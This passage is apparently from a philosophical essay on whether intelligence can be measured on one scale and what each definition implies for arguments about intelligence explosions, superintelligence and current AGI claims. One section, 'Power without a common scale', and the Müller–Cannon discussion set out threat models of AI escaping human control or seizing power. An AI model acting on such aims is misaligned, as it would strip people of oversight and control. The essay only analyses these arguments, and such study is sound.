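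A ranking also shows that the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-5 is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because the first gap includes the second. But it can't show whether the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Many people were more impressed by the step to GPT-4. An early version of Epoch's index made the step to GPT-5 about twice as large, and METR's horizons, in plain minutes, make it about thirty times as large.

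## What each definition implies about superintelligence, 1965 to 2026

The best-known argument that machines will far surpass human intelligence is older than any of these scales. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned roughly as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
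2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

Good did not need a single scale for the first three steps. His machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, so it ranks above people however one weights the activities. These steps only require ranking performance within each activity, and the word "far" doesn't matter until step 4.

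Step 4 needs more support. If people built the first machine, its design is within human ability, and a better designer can exceed that ability and so improve on itself. But a series of ever better machines need not explode. Scores of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on keep rising but never reach 2. Whether the series explodes depends on the size of the improvements, which can't be compared without units of intelligence.

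Good called his machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

### As far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. His "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

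| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. There will be AI | An order |
| 2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ | An order |
| 3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | Equal steps, and a true zero for the argument behind it |

Together, these premises imply that there will be AI++. Chalmers qualifies each premise with the condition that nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision not to build such machines. He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others.

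The comparison with a mouse makes the third premise a claim about distances between levels of intelligence. Suppose the mouse scores 1, the most intelligent human 10 and a machine 19. The two gaps are equal, so the machine just qualifies as AI++. Taking logarithms keeps the order but changes the scores to 0, 1 and 1.28, and the machine then falls far short of AI++.

Chalmers supports the third premise with his "proportionality thesis", that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation will be over 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Both calculations assume that intelligence is measured on a scale with a true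 zero, because percentage gains are meaningless without one.

Chalmers acknowledges that for any measure on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore allows only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough for the conclusion to be interesting. That is a weak safeguard if people can't agree whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 was the bigger step. Few critics pressed him on the thesis, and in his reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, he expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on it.

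Chalmers leaves intelligence undefined but assumes that some measure of it gives every system a value that depends only on the system's behaviour. For people who reject that assumption, he offers a version of the argument for an intelligence explosion that uses specific abilities instead. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, so that each system can build another that is better at programming by at least a fixed factor. It also needs an ability we care about, such as scientific reasoning, that rises to any given level once programming ability is high enough. If both conditions hold, programming ability grows explosively and scientific reasoning rises with it.

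This version is much harder to dismiss because it doesn't require intelligence to be one thing. But it still needs a ratio scale for programming, and the correlations between abilities become crucial. Chalmers thinks an explosion in programming ability is more likely to bring better science than greater happiness, and warns that abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines.

### Infinity in 18 months

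The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Like Good, he compares minds domain by domain. When he turns to how fast superintelligence might arrive, however, he treats intelligence as a single number. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

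Bostrom's "optimisation power" is the amount of skilled design effort, not Yudkowsky's measure of success with the same name. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. His argument then runs:

1. Intelligence rises at a rate equal to design effort divided by recalcitrance.
2. Once machines do much of the design work, effort rises with their intelligence.
3. Recalcitrance will probably be low at that stage.
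4. Machines will therefore probably go from human level to superintelligence in anything from minutes to a few years.

The first premise requires equal units, since recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit of intelligence gained. The third premise depends on which units are used, because a step that looks easy on one scale can look enormous on another.

In one of Bostrom's models, Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18. Those figures follow from simple assumptions. Suppose that human effort alone would double a machine's intelligence every 18 months. The machine starts out contributing as much effort as people do, and its contribution grows with its intelligence. If I is its intelligence and starts at 1, then

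dI/dt = I(I + 1)/k

with k at about 26 months. The total effort is I + 1, the machine's share plus the human share, and recalcitrance is k/I, so each further unit gets easier. The last column below rescales the result without changing the order.

| Months | Intelligence, I | Rescaled as I/(I + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 0.79 |
| Just under 18 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
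| 18 | Infinite | 1 |

On the rescaled measure, intelligence rises by half a point in a year and a half. Legg and Hutter's scale also has a maximum of 1, so no machine could become infinitely intelligent by that measure.

### The four definitions in the same argument

IQ is the first of these definitions to fail above the human range. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that learning a future AI had an IQ of 6,455 would tell us very little, because the AI might be a set of special-purpose algorithms that answer test questions very well and do little else. The score also has no meaning as a number. It is about 424 standard deviations above the average, and on the bell curve only one person in 10^39,000 would rank that high. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody could assemble a norm group large enough to establish the score. If a machine outscores every person on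 a test, we can rank it above them, but IQ provides no way to measure how far above them it is.

Predictive loss allows better comparisons, but it can't fall below the entropy of the data. Shannon's lower estimate of that entropy for English text was 0.6 bits per letter. Suppose that figure is right and a model has reached 0.8. If each successor halves the remaining gap, their losses will be 0.7, 0.65, 0.625 and so on, and their total improvement will always be less than 0.2 bits per letter.

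The floor is much lower for other data. In an archive of 600-digit numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, the first number determines the other two. The floor for predicting the factors is therefore zero, but nobody could predict them without an extraordinary method of factoring. How far a superintelligent predictor could outdo people thus depends on the data.

Reaching the floor may also take a very large amount of computing. Researchers have found that loss falls as a power of the computing used in training, and an early estimate of the exponent was about 0.05. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing. Thorstad notes that such laws do not provide the proportionality Chalmers's argument needs.

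The goal-based definition suits the argument best, because nothing in it ties success to human abilities. It also fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A tester can reward an agent for curing diseases or for making paper clips, and the formula for its intelligence stays the same. But Legg and Hutter's scale has an upper limit of 1, which is a problem for Chalmers. If a human scores 0.3, no machine can score more than about 3.3 times as high, let alone 100 times. A defender can reply that the last hundredth of a point might include abilities that would transform the world. If so, the score no longer shows how much a gain matters.

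On Deutsch's view, only some kinds of superintelligence are possible. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes three: a mind that works faster than ours, a group of minds that work well together, and a mind of higher quality that can do things people can't do in practice. Deutsch can accept the first two, but he denies that any mind could have explanations that people could not in principle grasp, given enough time and memory. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) makes the narrower claim that, by the known laws of physics, no machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory can't. A more advanced machine could only compute the same things in fewer steps.

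Fewer steps could matter a great deal. A mind a thousand times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion". If computer designers double processing speed every two years of their own working time, and the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one and the next takes six months. All the doublings together would take four years if physical limits didn't stop them. Chalmers and Deutsch don't count speed as intelligence, but the distinction would matter little to people competing with such a machine.

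### Fishing in a deep pond

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent quantity, but he objects that it won't grow fast enough for long enough. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, but the research effort behind each doubling grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

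A single slow stage can also hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of the work speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth doesn't, the whole process gets only ten times faster. New chip factories and power stations take time to build, however clever their designer.

Fast growth also tends to end. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026, much as Bostrom's model reaches infinity after 18 months. The actual population on that date was a little over eight billion.

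Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by suggesting that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. The second point is strong because it separates intelligence from the ability to design intelligent systems, and the thesis depends on the two rising together.

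Thorstad's argument also has a gap, because progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Chip makers kept up the doublings by adding people and money, and AI companies could add researchers far faster by copying a program.

Thorstad's evidence about growth also depends on the scale. He wrote that exponential increases in computing had brought at best linear gains in performance, and invited his opponents to name a measure that consistently grew exponentially. METR's time horizon has since grown exponentially, while Epoch's index has risen in something closer to a straight line over the same years. His argument about transistors is stronger. The number on the best chips grew 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

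### Davis, Pinker and a faster Einstein

In a 2015 review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as one number that can grow without limit. Davis argued that Bostrom's conclusion about speed depends on this assumption, even if Bostrom could call it a simplification.

Davis was criticizing a picture that Bostrom took from Yudkowsky, in which the village idiot and Einstein stand almost side by side on a line that starts at a mouse. The picture suggests that a machine that has advanced from the mouse to the village idiot will soon pass Einstein. Davis accepted that the two humans are close together compared with the mouse, but he saw no reason to expect engineers to cover the short distance quickly, since we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about what all people have in common.

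The record since then gives mixed support to the idea that the idiot and Einstein are close together on a single line of intelligence. Language models fit it, since they went from well below experts on graduate-level science questions to above them in little more than a year, between late 2023 and the end of 2024. Chess programs don't, since they took 30 years to get from the level of an ordinary tournament amateur, in 1967, to beating the world champion.

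The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the concept of superintelligence in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker thinks of intelligence as the use of information to reach a particular goal in a particular environment, and objects to treating it as an all-powerful elixir. The best self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to be a good babysitter. In his view, people who define a superintelligence as "smarter than us in every way" still have to explain what "smarter" means.

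Aaronson answered by imagining a machine with Einstein's thought processes, running thousands of times faster. Whatever intelligence is, he argued, it would be odd to deny that such a machine went beyond human ability. This rebuts the charge that superintelligence is meaningless, because the comparison needs only a measure of speed. But it doesn't show how much the machine would achieve. Einstein spent his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that failed, and a faster Einstein might have failed in the same way within a week. He would also still have had to wait for an eclipse to test general relativity.

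### Two meanings of intelligence in one argument

Many people fear superintelligence because of what it might want. In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reduced that fear to two premises:

1. AI may become superintelligent, and people would then lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

They argued that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two premises. The first premise is about general intelligence, which lets people think about anything, including whether their goals are worth pursuing. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that somebody else has set. A machine with general intelligence might ask whether the world needs more paper clips. If the meaning changes, the two premises don't combine into a valid argument.

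One reply is to use the instrumental meaning throughout, as Legg and Hutter's definition does. The agents it ranks highest succeed in a huge range of environments without ever examining what the reward is for. Müller and Cannon would then doubt the first premise, because they would question whether a machine that never examines its goals could outmanoeuvre people at everything. I think it is a mistake to assume that it couldn't. The chess program Stockfish beats every human without evaluating whether chess is worthwhile, and a machine could revise thousands of intermediate plans while keeping one final aim.

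Another reply keeps the general meaning and denies that reflection would make the machine harmless. A confidence trickster can understand what his victims want and why stealing from them is wrong, and still steal from them. A machine that reflected on its goals would have to judge them by some standard, and that standard might be the goals it already had. Deutsch would side with Müller and Cannon here, because he regards goals as ideas that an intelligent mind criticises and changes along with its other ideas. So whether the orthogonality thesis is plausible depends partly on which definition of intelligence one chooses.

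Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, questions whether prediction or reward would describe a superintelligence at all. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), he suggests that it might not experience time as a steady flow, in which case prediction might matter less to it. He also suggests that seeking reward might be a habit of young minds that live with scarcity. He mentions the ocean that covers a planet in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. It appears to be intelligent but takes no recognisable interest in human purposes.

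Goertzel's thoughts are speculative, as he says. Whatever its experience is like, a mind can't reliably bring about a result in our world without somehow allowing for what will happen next. But his worry shows a weakness in tests based on reward. The ocean would score badly if it ignored the rewards, and the testers could conclude that it was stupid.

### Power without a common scale

Most of these objections don't apply to a much simpler argument. A machine that was better than any person or organisation at persuasion, breaking into computers, military planning, making money and designing weapons could probably take power from people, or give power to whoever controlled it. This argument doesn't require combining those abilities into one number, and it holds even if the machine can't fold laundry or appreciate music.

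This argument requires a ranking in each domain and some idea of the margin. Contests often provide a measure of the margin. In chess, a rating advantage of 400 points means an expected score of about 91 per cent, but that figure can't be converted into a margin in persuasion.

This definition also avoids the proportionality thesis. The machine could reach this position through decades of ordinary engineering, without an intelligence explosion. The definition may require more than a machine needs to be dangerous, since a system that was exceptional only at designing viruses could do terrible harm.

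The weak point is the step from ability to power. The cleverest people rarely run countries, and physicists who can design a nuclear bomb don't decide where to drop it. Power also depends on money, armies, trust and being in the right place. A defender can answer that people would voluntarily hand over many of these things to a machine that was better at making money or planning a campaign. That seems plausible, but it depends on how institutions behave as well as on how intelligent the machine is.

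### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that machines will ever overtake people in nearly everything. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they reject what they call the linear model, in which AI moves up a single scale from narrow skill to human level and then to superintelligence. They define intelligence as using information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that no weighting of goals and environments is neutral, so for any formula that gives a system a score of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

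They also think the human level is a poor landmark. Apes are presumably generally intelligent, although they can't spell. People can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads or sense electric fields in water, and almost all human plans would fail at the bottom of the sea, so a dolphin could make up a test that every human would fail.

Instead of a scale, they propose comparing other intelligences with ours. An intelligence is familiar if it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it, and strange if it doesn't. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. AI is the strangest yet because it has a different structure, history and needs, so it is likely to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "savant systems" for machines that far exceed people in some respects and fall below them in others.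 Schneider warns that anyone who waits for a machine just like us before worrying about superintelligence may wait too long.

Their best example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had correctly labelled a strawberry now labels it a toy poodle. Critics such as Gary Marcus have taken such errors as evidence that these programs never learned the concepts. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation. They altered photographs so that a program would misclassify them, for example a dog as a cat, and then gave each photograph the program's mistaken label. To a person, the labels looked wrong. But a new program trained only on these pictures recognised ordinary, correctly labelled photographs far better than chance. The invisible changes must therefore have carried real information about what cats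 look like in photographs, which the programs were using and people couldn't see.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that an absurd mistake doesn't by itself disprove great ability, and that a brilliant result in one area doesn't prove breadth. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A high IQ score goes with other abilities in humans, but that correlation need not hold outside our species.

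The first consequence seems right, but frequent mistakes still matter to anyone who has to rely on the machine. A surgeon who made an absurd mistake in one of every hundred operations would soon lose her licence, even if she performed the rest brilliantly.

The second is right that one brilliant result doesn't prove breadth, but it gives such a result too little weight as evidence. Ilić and Gignac found strong correlations between benchmarks, so an excellent score on one is a good reason to expect high scores on the others. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, which Haznitrama and colleagues used, barely predicted models' benchmark averages. A brilliant result is therefore evidence of breadth only across the kinds of task on which machines' scores have been found to rise together.

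Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over machines as long as human and machine minds are built differently. Their argument makes this likely but not certain, because developers can find the remaining gaps and work on them. A strange mind, meaning one that works differently from ours and finds different tasks hard, could also beat us at everything we care about, because it could be better at its worst subject than we are at our best.

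### Does AI already have human-level intelligence?

In February 2026 *Nature* published a Comment by the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current language models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They did not claim that the models are superintelligent, and thought that much of the resistance to their view came from confusing general intelligence with superintelligence.

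Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they used. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, where GPT-4.5 passed for human 73 per cent of the time in a 2025 experiment. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several subjects. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that models had reached the first two tiers, and pointed out that we call people intelligent on much less evidence. No individual can do every task, and people also confidently state things they have misremembered.

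In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that success on benchmarks isn't general intelligence. Developers can train models on questions like those in the tests, and similar answers can come from quite different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs of people, including ones they have never seen, but nobody infers that they could reason about people. In a study of how reliable news sources are, language models often reached the same verdicts as human judges, but when there was little evidence, the humans tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

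The warnings from Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply in part to both sides. Marcus's introduction to the reply gives an example of a ridiculous AI failure, which on its own is no evidence against general intelligence. The difference in caution is better evidence, because it is a pattern across many judgements. The four academics don't rest their case on one brilliant result, so the warning about breadth only partly applies to them. But olympiad problems, doctoral questions and conversation are all done with text, and success at them may be weak evidence of ability at other things people can do.

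They first defined general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. In the Daily Nous discussion *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story notes that they later exclude control of the body and say that requiring it would be biased towards humans. The exclusion is defensible, since Stephen Hawking could hardly move and was plainly intelligent. But a definition based on what humans can do is already biased towards humans, and leaving out movement effectively gives a large part of human ability a weight of zero.

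In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raises an older objection, that a big enough table of stored replies could pass any typed test and yet have no intelligence. He concludes that behaviour is never enough and that it matters how a system produces its answers. The principle is sound, but language models are not such tables. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible strings of 100 words, far too many to store replies for, so a model that answers new questions well must work out at least part of the answer. Maudlin replies that his point was only about what the concept means.

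Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, claims that we can already fully explain what language models do. Because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, he sees no need to suppose that they are intelligent. He thinks that establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism can't explain. People might fail this test too. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the firing of neurons, that wouldn't show that people lack intelligence. Knowing how a model was trained also leaves much unexplained, and Bergen told the university that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

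*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, objects more to the question than to the answer. It argues that if human intelligence is a mix of abilities, "human-level" doesn't name one level, and the answer to the *Nature* headline is yes for some abilities and no for others. The four academics accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases without one. That works for a person and for a pocket calculator, which they agree isn't intelligent, but it helps less with a system that does doctoral mathematics and can't remember what it learned last week.

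Their top tier has since become relevant. November's proof of VP ≠ VNP may or may not count as a revolutionary discovery, but it is a brilliant result in one area. Claude Fable 5 produced a result of that kind in July, on the Jacobian conjecture, and still did badly on Epoch AI's test of invention.
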